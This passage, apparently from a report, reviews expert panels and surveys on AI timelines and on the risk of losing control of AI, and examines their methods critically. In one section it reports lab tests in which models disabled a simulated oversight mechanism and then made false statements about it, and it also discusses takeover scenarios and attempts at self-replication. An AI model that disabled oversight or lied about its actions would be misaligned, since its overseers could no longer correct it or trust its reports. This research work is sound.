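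The place had symbolic value because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, during a moratorium on their own experiments. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stressed how different AI's position was. The biologists had urgently needed to deal with a sudden new ability to modify genes, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's pace somewhat disappointing.

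The panel's members expected AI to bring great improvements in healthcare, transport, education, commerce and scientific research. The chairs reported "overall skepticism" among the members about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The members still thought it worth researching how to verify what complex systems will do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was.

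The subgroup on control also advised the field to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". It suggested that scientists explain the reasons for their "overall comfort" and direct people's attention to shorter-term problems.

The chairs' report gives almost none of those reasons. Horvitz and Selman say that the panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but they do not explain which step of the argument the members rejected. The members may have thought that machines would never be able to design better machines, that this would happen slowly, or that people could control the result. Each view would imply something different about what to watch for. The 2009 document was only an interim report, and AAAI's page on the panel still does not offer a longer one. The panel also included none of the futurists whose views it dismissed, so no member had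 a strong motive to demand the missing argument.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency". Its members had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. His main explanation was that machines had finally begun to see and hear, so engineers could connect decades of work on planning and reasoning to the real world. Much of this progress came from neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned, and he noted that the field had not predicted it.

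This is one co-chair's impression of his colleagues, not a count, and it concerns speed more than danger. But it weakens the panel's 2009 reassurance. Given how its chairs described the field, a natural guess is that the panel was unworried because it expected slow progress, and its members turned out to be poor at predicting its pace.

### No imminent threat

Horvitz later founded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, based at Stanford University, which appoints a new panel about every five years. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), came from a panel under Peter Stone, who had served on the AAAI panel. The panel considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030 and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Unlike the 2009 panel, it explained why, saying that nobody had built a machine with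 long-term goals and intentions of its own or was likely to do so in the near future.

The word "imminent" limits the sentence enough that a person who expected a takeover in 2060 could have signed it. The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), has a chapter on the most pressing dangers of AI that covers harms from systems already in use: too much faith in technical fixes, statistical prediction in criminal justice, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine. The word "pressing" limits the chapter in a similar way, because a distant danger can be very large without being pressing. Neither report therefore provides much evidence about what its panel expected in the long run.

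### The AAAI panel of 2025

Francesca Rossi of IBM, AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, picked 24 researchers for another panel. They worked with her from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly through monthly online calls, and AAAI published their report in March (AAAI, 2025). Seven members had also served on the 2008–09 panel, including both of its chairs.

The chapter on ethics and safety, chaired by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, treats loss of control much more seriously than the 2009 report did. It lays out the argument that objectives are very hard to specify correctly, so machines more capable than us would probably pursue the wrong ones and we couldn't stop them. Conitzer and Russell also ask what the early warning signs of AI systems "escaping human control" might be. The association's 2009 panel had wanted to reassure the public about this possibility. However, Russell is one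 of the argument's best-known proponents, and different chairs might have written a different chapter. The report doesn't indicate how many of the other members find the argument convincing.

Rossi also wanted the opinion of the wider AAAI community, so the panel ran a survey, which 475 people answered. About 20% were students. Academia was the main affiliation for 67% and corporate research for 19%. Just over half of respondents (53%) were from North America, 20% were from Asia and 19% were from Europe.

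The best-known result is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed test, so respondents may have had different machines in mind. Fortune (2025) contrasted the result with the forecasts of company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said AGI could arrive as early as 2026. It also linked the result to the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that scaling up large language models would not be enough. The survey question was broader than LeCun's claim because it covered all current approaches.

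The survey result was also narrower than some headlines suggested. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the scepticism to "a panel of hundreds", which confuses the panel with the people who answered its survey. Respondents could doubt that scaling was enough to reach AGI and still think it necessary, or expect AGI soon by some other method.

Two features of the survey make the 76% less reliable. Respondents volunteered and chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with bodies, so the 76% is probably based on answers from well under 475 people. Many respondents may also have preferred older methods. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they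 manipulate explicit facts and rules instead of patterns learned from data.

AI has improved very quickly since the survey, so anyone who expected current approaches to stall soon afterwards was wrong. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). On a test of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%.

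It is harder to say whether the majority was wrong, because that depends on what counts as scaling up a current approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains came increasingly from further training after the initial stage, and from letting models use more computing power while they answer, rather than from larger models alone. These methods are more naturally read as extensions of the same large neural networks, with more computing power used at different stages, though a sceptic could call them the new ideas that the field needed. If they are extensions, the sceptics' position has weakened considerably since March 2025, although high test scores do not show whether a machine can do everything that skilled people do.

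### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned this series of reports after a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 30 people write the text, and specialists review early drafts. A fuller draft goes to senior advisers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose systems the report assesses. Reviewers can object, but the writers decide what to change.

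The contributors include people with opposite views on takeover. The writing group included Kapoor, who expects people to remain in control, and Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The senior advisers included Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has often warned that AI might take over. Such a group would be unlikely to agree on a probability of takeover.

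They did agree to write that current systems lack the capabilities that a loss of control would require, though they are improving in relevant areas. Some of the evidence comes from laboratory tests. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. But models still failed at key steps of copying themselves to new computers, such as passing identity checks to rent cloud servers. The report covers research published before December 2025, so these conclusions apply to models about a year older than those now in use.

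The report's wording about the future is looser. According to a summary by Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the report cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control "vary widely". The first edition, published in January 2025, gave a little more detail. Some experts thought loss of control within several years implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought the likelihood modest but the potential harm great enough to deserve attention. Neither edition gives the share of experts who held each view. "Vary widely" could describe a field in which 95% of experts see almost no danger and 5% expect disaster, or one that is evenly split, and a government might reasonably respond differently to the two.

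The *International AI Safety Report 2026* handles disagreement better in its section on jobs. Some economists expect small effects on total employment, others large falls in wages and employment if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. According to the report, much of this dispute comes from different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do almost everything more cheaply than people and whether the economy will create new kinds of work. A reader can then follow the evidence on those two points.

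For AI's abilities up to 2030, the writers also used methods that do not depend on agreement. These included forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. The writers acknowledged a lack of uncertainty estimates and detailed threat modelling on loss of control.

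### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). The members serve in a personal capacity. Bengio chairs this panel too, with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

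The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. It compares the breadth of AI's effects to that of the steam engine, electricity and the internet, but the panel is much less certain about the size of the economic effect. The forecasts it collected range from a productivity increase of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output grows about tenfold while real wages fall sharply.

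The panel sounds more worried about control than Bengio's other group did in February. It warns that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more autonomy, and that existing oversight cannot adequately manage that risk. It concludes that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that evidence of agents violating their instructions is growing.

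The difference probably comes partly from definitions. The February report meant only a near-irreversible loss of control, but the United Nations panel wrote of losing control of "one or more AI agents", which could describe a runaway program that engineers shut down an hour later. Such an event is far more likely than a takeover, so the two groups could hold the same view of the future and still describe the risk very differently. The UN panel gave no probability for either event.

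The General Assembly restricted the panel to non-military uses of AI, so it cannot assess some of the routes to takeover that worry people most. In several takeover scenarios, including the race ending of *AI 2027*, much of the danger comes from AI systems that governments have put in charge of weapons.

Respectable opinion has moved a long way since 2009, when the AAAI panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. The United Nations panel wrote that the field is advancing toward "ultimately, self-improving systems", and placed an "exponential acceleration of the technology" in the long term. But its summary mentions self-improving systems as though the outcome were settled, while the details come under a heading about possible trajectories. Readers cannot tell whether the members think self-improving AI is nearly certain or merely worth mentioning, or whether they expect it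 in five years or fifty.

### What agreement hides and what it adds

Readers of a joint text can rarely tell what the minority thought. "Overall skepticism" in 2009 could mean that all 25 members were sceptical or that 15 were. The UN panel's members affirm a "broad" agreement and need not endorse every point, but they do not identify the points on which they differ. Bengio's safety report likewise says that its contributors "differ on some points", and the belief it attributes to all of them is that open scientific discussion of AI is necessary.

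The 2025 AAAI survey provides a rare check on a panel's preferences. The chairs of the chapter on reasoning valued methods that guarantee a correct conclusion, but only 37.4% of respondents on that topic considered guaranteed correctness a requirement for calling something reasoning. The chairs suggested that the field might need to explain the importance of such methods better. They may be right, but without the survey, readers would not have known that most of those respondents took a different view.

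A jointly written judgement is also hard to prove wrong. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance of some event by 2030, and does the same for a hundred other events, anyone can later check how many happened. The "low likelihood" of 2009 has no date or number, so nobody can score it. Panels that agree also may not be independent of each other. Bengio chairs one of the two international groups, co-chairs the other and contributed to the AAAI's 2025 chapter on AGI. The UN panel also cites his safety report as evidence for some of its claims about alignment.

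A panel's report can still explain what would have to happen before people lost control of AI, which an ordinary questionnaire cannot. That explanation is more useful than a percentage to someone deciding which abilities to test for or which permissions to withhold from an AI agent. A panel's drafters also have to define their terms, cite evidence and answer critics, while a poll respondent may spend a minute on a question about human extinction and never meet an objection. Claims that survive review by people who strongly disagree are somewhat more credible as a result. Kapoor and Hinton both contributed to a report which concludes that the systems of 2025 could not yet escape human control, so that conclusion is unlikely to reflect only one camp's assumptions, even though neither man formally endorsed every line.

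A panel could provide both kinds of evidence by publishing its members' individual estimates beside the agreed text. Michie had part of this idea at Villa Serbelloni, where he gave participants two copies of the same questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. Comparing the answers would show how widely the participants disagreed and whether a week of argument had changed anyone's mind. None of the later panels published its members' individual estimates of the probability of losing control of AI, before or after their discussions.

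## Questionnaires on how much AI will be able to do

Unlike the panels, a questionnaire collects a separate estimate from each expert. But respondents may understand the same words differently. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, the answers to two questions that mean almost the same thing were 69 years apart.

### How the Expert Survey on Progress in AI works

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The first round covered two conferences, and 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied (21%), according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The 2022 round went to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences and got 738 responses (17%).

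In 2023 the organisers tried to reach everyone who had published at any of six venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that they collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 and received 2,778 responses, 15% of the working addresses. About a sixth as many people, 475, volunteered for the AAAI's 2025 survey.

AI Impacts reports in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) that the organisers first offered $50 to about 1,000 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,000. Those offered money replied much more often, so the organisers then offered it to everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to guard against non-response bias, which is a bigger worry for the survey's questions about extinction.

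Each respondent sees a random subset of the questions. In 2023 the organisers analysed 1,714 forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 774 of full automation of labor (FAOL) and around 250 for each of 39 specific tasks. Random assignment keeps the survey short and also lets the organisers test how wording affects answers. If large random groups give very different answers to two versions of a question, the difference is almost certainly due to the question rather than the respondents. The organisers also tested questions by asking people to say aloud what they thought each one meant, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

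AI Impacts has published the results of the 2024 round. The headline, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that forecasts moved earlier again. The 2023 round is still the largest of the four.

### Every task, or every occupation

The two main questions are about work in general. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) means that they can do the same for every occupation. Respondents were to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

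| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents to the whole survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. But the dates given for the two questions differed by far more than that, by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

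The forecasts also put the two milestones in the wrong order. FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The mismatch is just as clear in the raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski (2024) tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so the statistical analysis did not create it. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years, but the median for every occupation in the same period was 2%.

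The organisers do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ so much. One possible reason is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This can't explain much by itself. By around 2050, the combined forecast is about 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL. For disruption alone to explain that gap, respondents would have to think there was roughly a 60% chance of such a disruption by then (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), which would be remarkably pessimistic.

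Another possibility is that "occupation" makes people think of physical work, and "task" of things done on a computer. An earlier question provides some evidence against this. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Few of the computing jobs involve much physical work. Respondents may have named them because people see most clearly how hard their own work is.

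That exercise may have shifted the answers. People who got the FAOL question had just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for the hardest job they could think of. Someone who has just spent two minutes thinking about the difficulties of surgery will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who hasn't. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when hospitals would actually dismiss their surgeons, which would take longer.

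The gap is a serious problem for anyone using the survey to learn how much researchers think AI will be able to do. Going by the 2047 date, AI researchers seem to expect machines to cover the whole range of human work within the careers of people now starting out, but going by the 2116 date, they seem to expect some work to stay beyond machines for longer than most people now alive will live. The same profession gave both answers in the same month, so we can't tell from the survey which of these the typical researcher believed, and many probably had no settled belief until they read the question.

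### Specific tasks and what comes after

Forecasts for specific tasks fit the earlier date better. In 2023 the combined forecast gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, including folding laundry and building a payment website from scratch. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists the exceptions:

| Task | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
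| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish | 22 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 27 |

AI has already reached some of these milestones ahead of the predicted dates, especially in mathematics. Even in 2023, the dates were hard to reconcile with a 93-year wait for FAOL, because it isn't obvious which jobs would take machines another 66 years to learn after they could wire houses and solve famous open problems.

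The organisers also made an indirect estimate by asking people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they joined it, and projecting that rate forward. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the HLMI forecast of 24. Most respondents said that progress had sped up during their careers, so assuming a constant rate would, if anything, give too late a date. On the other hand, areas such as speech recognition don't add up to all human work, so they could reach human level while AI still couldn't do a great deal of other work.

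Some respondents were asked to assume that HLMI exists and estimate what would follow. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Most therefore doubted the sudden leap in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios, but the typical respondent did not expect AI to stop at the human level.

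### From three answers to one date

ESPAI collects forecasts of timing in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years until an event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that the event will have happened within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. Each respondent gets the same format throughout.

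Logically, both formats measure the same belief, but they produce different answers. In 2023, answers in the fixed-probabilities format put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those in the fixed-years format put it 34 years away. The fixed-probabilities format may lead people to give earlier dates because it assumes that HLMI will become 90% likely at some point. Someone who doubts that has to write "never", whereas in the fixed-years format they can enter a low probability. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the organisers give them equal weight.

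To combine the answers, they fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points. The curve gives that person's probability for every year, including years the survey did not mention. They then average the curves year by year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Suppose there are only three respondents, and their curves give these probabilities that machines will be able to do every task:

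| | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Cleo | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Mean | 27% | 48% | 70% |
| Median | 20% | 50% | 90% |

The mean reaches 50% soon after 2050 and the median reaches it in 2050, so either would give about the same headline date. But by 2100 the mean is 20 points below the median, because Cleo's doubts pull it down while the median follows Ben's forecast. In the early years the mean is above the median, because Ana's confidence raises it. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data for every milestone he compared.

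Averaging probabilities also lets the organisers keep answers of "never". They enter each one as 100 million years, which adds almost nothing to the probability in any year that matters, so the exact number makes no difference. If they averaged the years instead, a few such answers would dominate the result. For an even chance of FAOL, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities format was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

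### A reanalysis with a single date

Adamczewski, whose reanalysis AI Impacts published in December 2024, thinks most readers will remember one number even if a paper carefully presents two. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and of those, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. AI Impacts had done the same when it announced the 2022 results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, where it admitted to "biasedly" leaving the FAOL answers out of its headline forecast.

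To fix this, he treated the two questions as versions of the same question and pooled the answers with equal weight. He also replaced the mean with the median and used more flexible curves that pass exactly through each person's three points. Pooling the answers and using the median changed the result, but the new curves hardly affected it.

| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
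|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations (FAOL), mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His calculation for FAOL with the original method gives 2110, close to the published 2116.)

A LessWrong post titled *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* presented the reanalysis, and its author offered to bet against people who expect advanced AI soon. The title is accurate for the 50% date, which is 26 years later than the usual one, but not for the 80% date, which is seven years earlier than the HLMI figure even though half of the pooled answers are about FAOL. The 80% date is earlier because the median gives less influence to people who think full automation is extremely remote. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice.

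He is moderately confident about pooling. It prevents people from picking whichever date suits them, but no expert answered the pooled question, and if respondents understood "tasks" and "occupations" as different things, 2073 is a compromise between answers to different questions. His work is probably more useful for showing how widely individuals disagree. The middle half of the experts put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. For FAOL by 2100, many put the chance near zero and many others near certainty, with relatively few in between, so a single date describes the views of hardly any of them.

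### What share of paid work

"Every task" is a demanding standard, because AI doesn't meet it until it can do even the hardest task. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked instead what share of tasks AI could do. They approached randomly chosen people at three conferences in summer 2018, two large ones in Stockholm and a smaller one on human-level AI in Prague. Of the 406 who gave an email address, 164 completed the survey.

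The median respondent in 2018 thought that AI could already do 21.5% of the different tasks that people were then paid to do, and that this would rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Nobody has a list of all paid tasks, so even the figure for 2018 was an impression. The measure also gives the same weight to a task done by ten people as to one done by ten million, so 60% of tasks could be much more or much less than 60% of work.

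Respondents also gave forecasts for 90% and 99% of tasks, with one set of dates for many separate systems that could do the work between them and another for a single system that could do it all. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues combined the answers by taking medians, which are shown below in years from 2018.

| What AI can do as well as a typical person | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
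| 50% of tasks, many systems | 3 | 12 | 28 |
| 90% of tasks, many systems | 10 | 25 | 49 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 16 | 33 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, many systems | 22 | 50 | 97 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 28 | 56 | 99 |

These answers are somewhat inconsistent too. If the best guess for 2028 is 60% of tasks, AI should reach 50% before then, yet the forecast chance of reaching 50% by about 2030 is only even.

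Still, the table is more informative about scope than ESPAI's two dates. Respondents expected the step from 90% to 99% of tasks to take as long as reaching 90%. An expert could believe that AI will do nearly all paid work by the 2040s but that the last few tasks will remain beyond it for decades, and a survey about only "every task" would record just the second belief. Respondents also expected a single general system to follow the collection of narrow ones by only six to eight years. If they are right, AI would not do most work through many limited services for long before there was a general agent to worry about.

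In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, every forecast differed statistically significantly by which conference a person attended, even after allowing for job, region and gender. People at the Prague meeting, which included the annual conference on artificial general intelligence, gave earlier dates and were more certain of them. They may know the subject better, but people also tend to choose a field because they think it will succeed. The overall medians therefore depend partly on how many respondents came from each conference. People at the Prague meeting completed 45 of the 164 surveys, and if they had completed half, the median dates would probably have been earlier. ESPAI seems less sensitive to this, since researchers from the four venues added in 2023 gave answers similar to those from the original two, but all six venues are mainstream.

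### Late dates and permanent limits

These surveys record what researchers believed between 2016 and 2023, before AI agents could do long stretches of work by themselves. Expectations have risen since. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact from AI in spring 2026 than they had nine months earlier. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence among people who had entered the project's previous forecasting survey. This date is not directly comparable with ESPAI's 2047, because it covers only cognitive tasks and comes from people who chose to take part in an AI forecasting exercise.

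Older surveys show that most researchers thought AI would remain limited for a long time. Respondents in ESPAI's first round put an even chance of HLMI 45 years away. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite two other surveys. Toby Walsh's survey of AI and robotics specialists, published in 2018, had medians of 2061 and 2065, and in Michie's 1972 poll most people thought human-level machines were at least 50 years away. The 2012 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom gave an earlier date, 2040, but over 40% of its respondents came from groups devoted to artificial general intelligence. Its definition was also easier to meet, requiring only that a machine do most professions as well as a typical person.

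The fixed-years format may not distinguish people who think machines will eventually be able to do every job, but not soon, from people who think they never will. Someone who would answer 2116 if asked for a date might give a 2% chance for the next 20 years, and so might someone who thinks AI will always be a set of tools for particular purposes.

Few surveys asked directly whether AI has permanent limits. The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues comes closest to counting the people who think it does, because the researchers treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never". By that measure, 15 of the 164 respondents (9%) thought AI would never do 99% of paid tasks, and five (3%) thought it would never do even half. The researchers left these answers out of their forecasts, which makes the published dates slightly too early. The true count may also be higher, because the survey had no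 "never" option and people who believed this had to enter a very large number of years.

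## Questionnaires on extinction and loss of control

Changing the wording of a question about AI's abilities can shift the dates researchers predict by decades. Their typical estimates of the chance of catastrophe look steadier, at 5% or 10% under every wording in the largest survey. It is much less clear what respondents mean by those numbers, or whether the many people who didn't answer the survey would have agreed.

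### "Takeover" in 1972

The oldest poll is also one of the few with a question that explicitly mentions takeover. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. About half of those who answered the question on the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called it "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected success in the field to enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

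Most respondents thought human-level machines were at least 50 years away, so many of those who saw a substantial risk were probably thinking of a distant one.

Very little is known about how the poll was conducted. Michie describes the participants in one sentence and does not explain who chose them, how many declined or how many answered the takeover question. AI Impacts (2015) could not establish whether Michie ran the poll himself. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the respondents as participants in a lecture series at University College London, but Michie says only that his article grew out of lectures there. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint the poll's answers about dates as percentages, but these add up to 62%, so they are more likely to be counts of people.

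The answers about takeover are also hard to interpret because they were given in words, not numbers. One person might call a 2% chance of losing control of human affairs "substantial" because so much is at stake, while another might keep the word for a 40% chance. Michie also did not define takeover. He went on to describe the danger that city dwellers would come to depend on automated networks, for services such as electricity, policing and banking, that nobody could fully understand or control. Some of the 67 respondents may have been thinking of a passive loss of control like this rather than of machines seizing power.

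### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups to fill in a short online form. They asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point, using their less demanding definition of a machine that can do most professions. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last two columns of the table give the mean probabilities for the two bad outcomes.

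| Group | Replies | Response rate | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 13% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 31% | 13% | 18% |

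Müller and Bostrom summed this up as about a one-in-three chance that the development turns out bad or extremely bad. That figure depends heavily on whom they invited. Two-thirds of the replies came from the two conference groups, which put the chance of a bad outcome at about 35%, while the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors put it at about 20%. For existential catastrophe alone, the conference groups' figures were two to four times as high as the others'. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) likewise objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI and that the largest and keenest group came from the conferences on general intelligence.

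The invitation told recipients that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which may have put off people who thought such dangers absurd. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If many others stayed away for the same reason, the results suffer from non-response bias, a distortion that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. Müller and Bostrom checked for this by pressing 28 people who had not replied, but only three then responded. They compared those three with the other respondents on the date of HLMI but not on its dangers, so the check cannot show whether non-response biased the answers about danger.

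Some of those who did reply disliked the question. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, Tom Ziemke objected that it forced people who doubted HLMI to assume it, which makes their answers hard to interpret. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely, 16.5% of respondents ticked "never". The one-in-three figure is a forecast conditional on HLMI being developed, and some of the people who contributed to it did not expect that to happen.

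Respondents also gave reasons for their views in the comments. Stuart Russell thought AI would be harder to manage than engineered organisms because intelligence is so general. Tom Dietterich saw little incentive to let broadly capable machines act on their own. He thought the chief danger was that they might manipulate people into acting for them, but he doubted this would happen because it would take collusion among several systems with different owners. Companies now sell AI agents that act on their own, so his point about incentives is much weaker, but his point about collusion is still unsettled.

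In 2016 Oren Etzioni surveyed fellows of the AAAI to try to refute the impression that experts were worried about superintelligence. He asked when it would arrive, and most chose "more than 25 years", which he took to mean that they did not consider it a threat. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, pointed out that the same answers could have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. The reply is right to reject Etzioni's inference, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 may still fear it, and his question did not measure that.

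### The four ESPAI questions

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), whose forecasts of HLMI and full automation are described above, includes two kinds of question about disaster. Every respondent gets the long-run value question, which is almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's. The worst of its five options is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Later, each person sees one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version asks for the probability that "future AI advances" cause this. Another replaces those words with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and a third keeps "future AI advances" but adds "within the next 100 years". Chance decides who gets which. These are the results for 2023, mostly as the final journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports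 them:

| Outcome | People | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on LessWrong, these people gave an average of 52% to the two good outcomes and 27% to the two bad ones. While 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad, nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Someone who answers "5%" is therefore quite likely to expect AI to turn out well.

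The organisers describe the answers to the four questions as mostly consistent, which the medians support, but the means are less consistent. Respondents gave extremely bad outcomes an average of 9%, yet the same people gave extinction or severe disempowerment an average of between 14% and 19%, depending on the version of the question. If anything, the first figure should be higher, because only that question assumes that HLMI exists, and "extremely bad" could cover disasters other than extinction and disempowerment. The answer format may explain part of the gap. A person with no idea can write 50% in an empty box, but the five-way question divides 100% among five outcomes, so giving 50% to the worst leaves only half for the other four. Some respondents may also not have regarded severe disempowerment as extremely bad, if they pictured people living comfortably under machines.

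The time limit made surprisingly little difference. The average was 14% with it and 16% without it, a gap small enough to be chance. Either respondents think the matter will be decided this century, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

### While expectations of AI rose

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Over the same period, the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the two extinction questions asked in both years hardly changed. This suggests that researchers did not think more capable AI simply meant more danger.

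The wider range of venues in 2023 may explain part of the fall. But the survey shows no sign that a year of rapid progress made the typical researcher more afraid of the worst outcomes.

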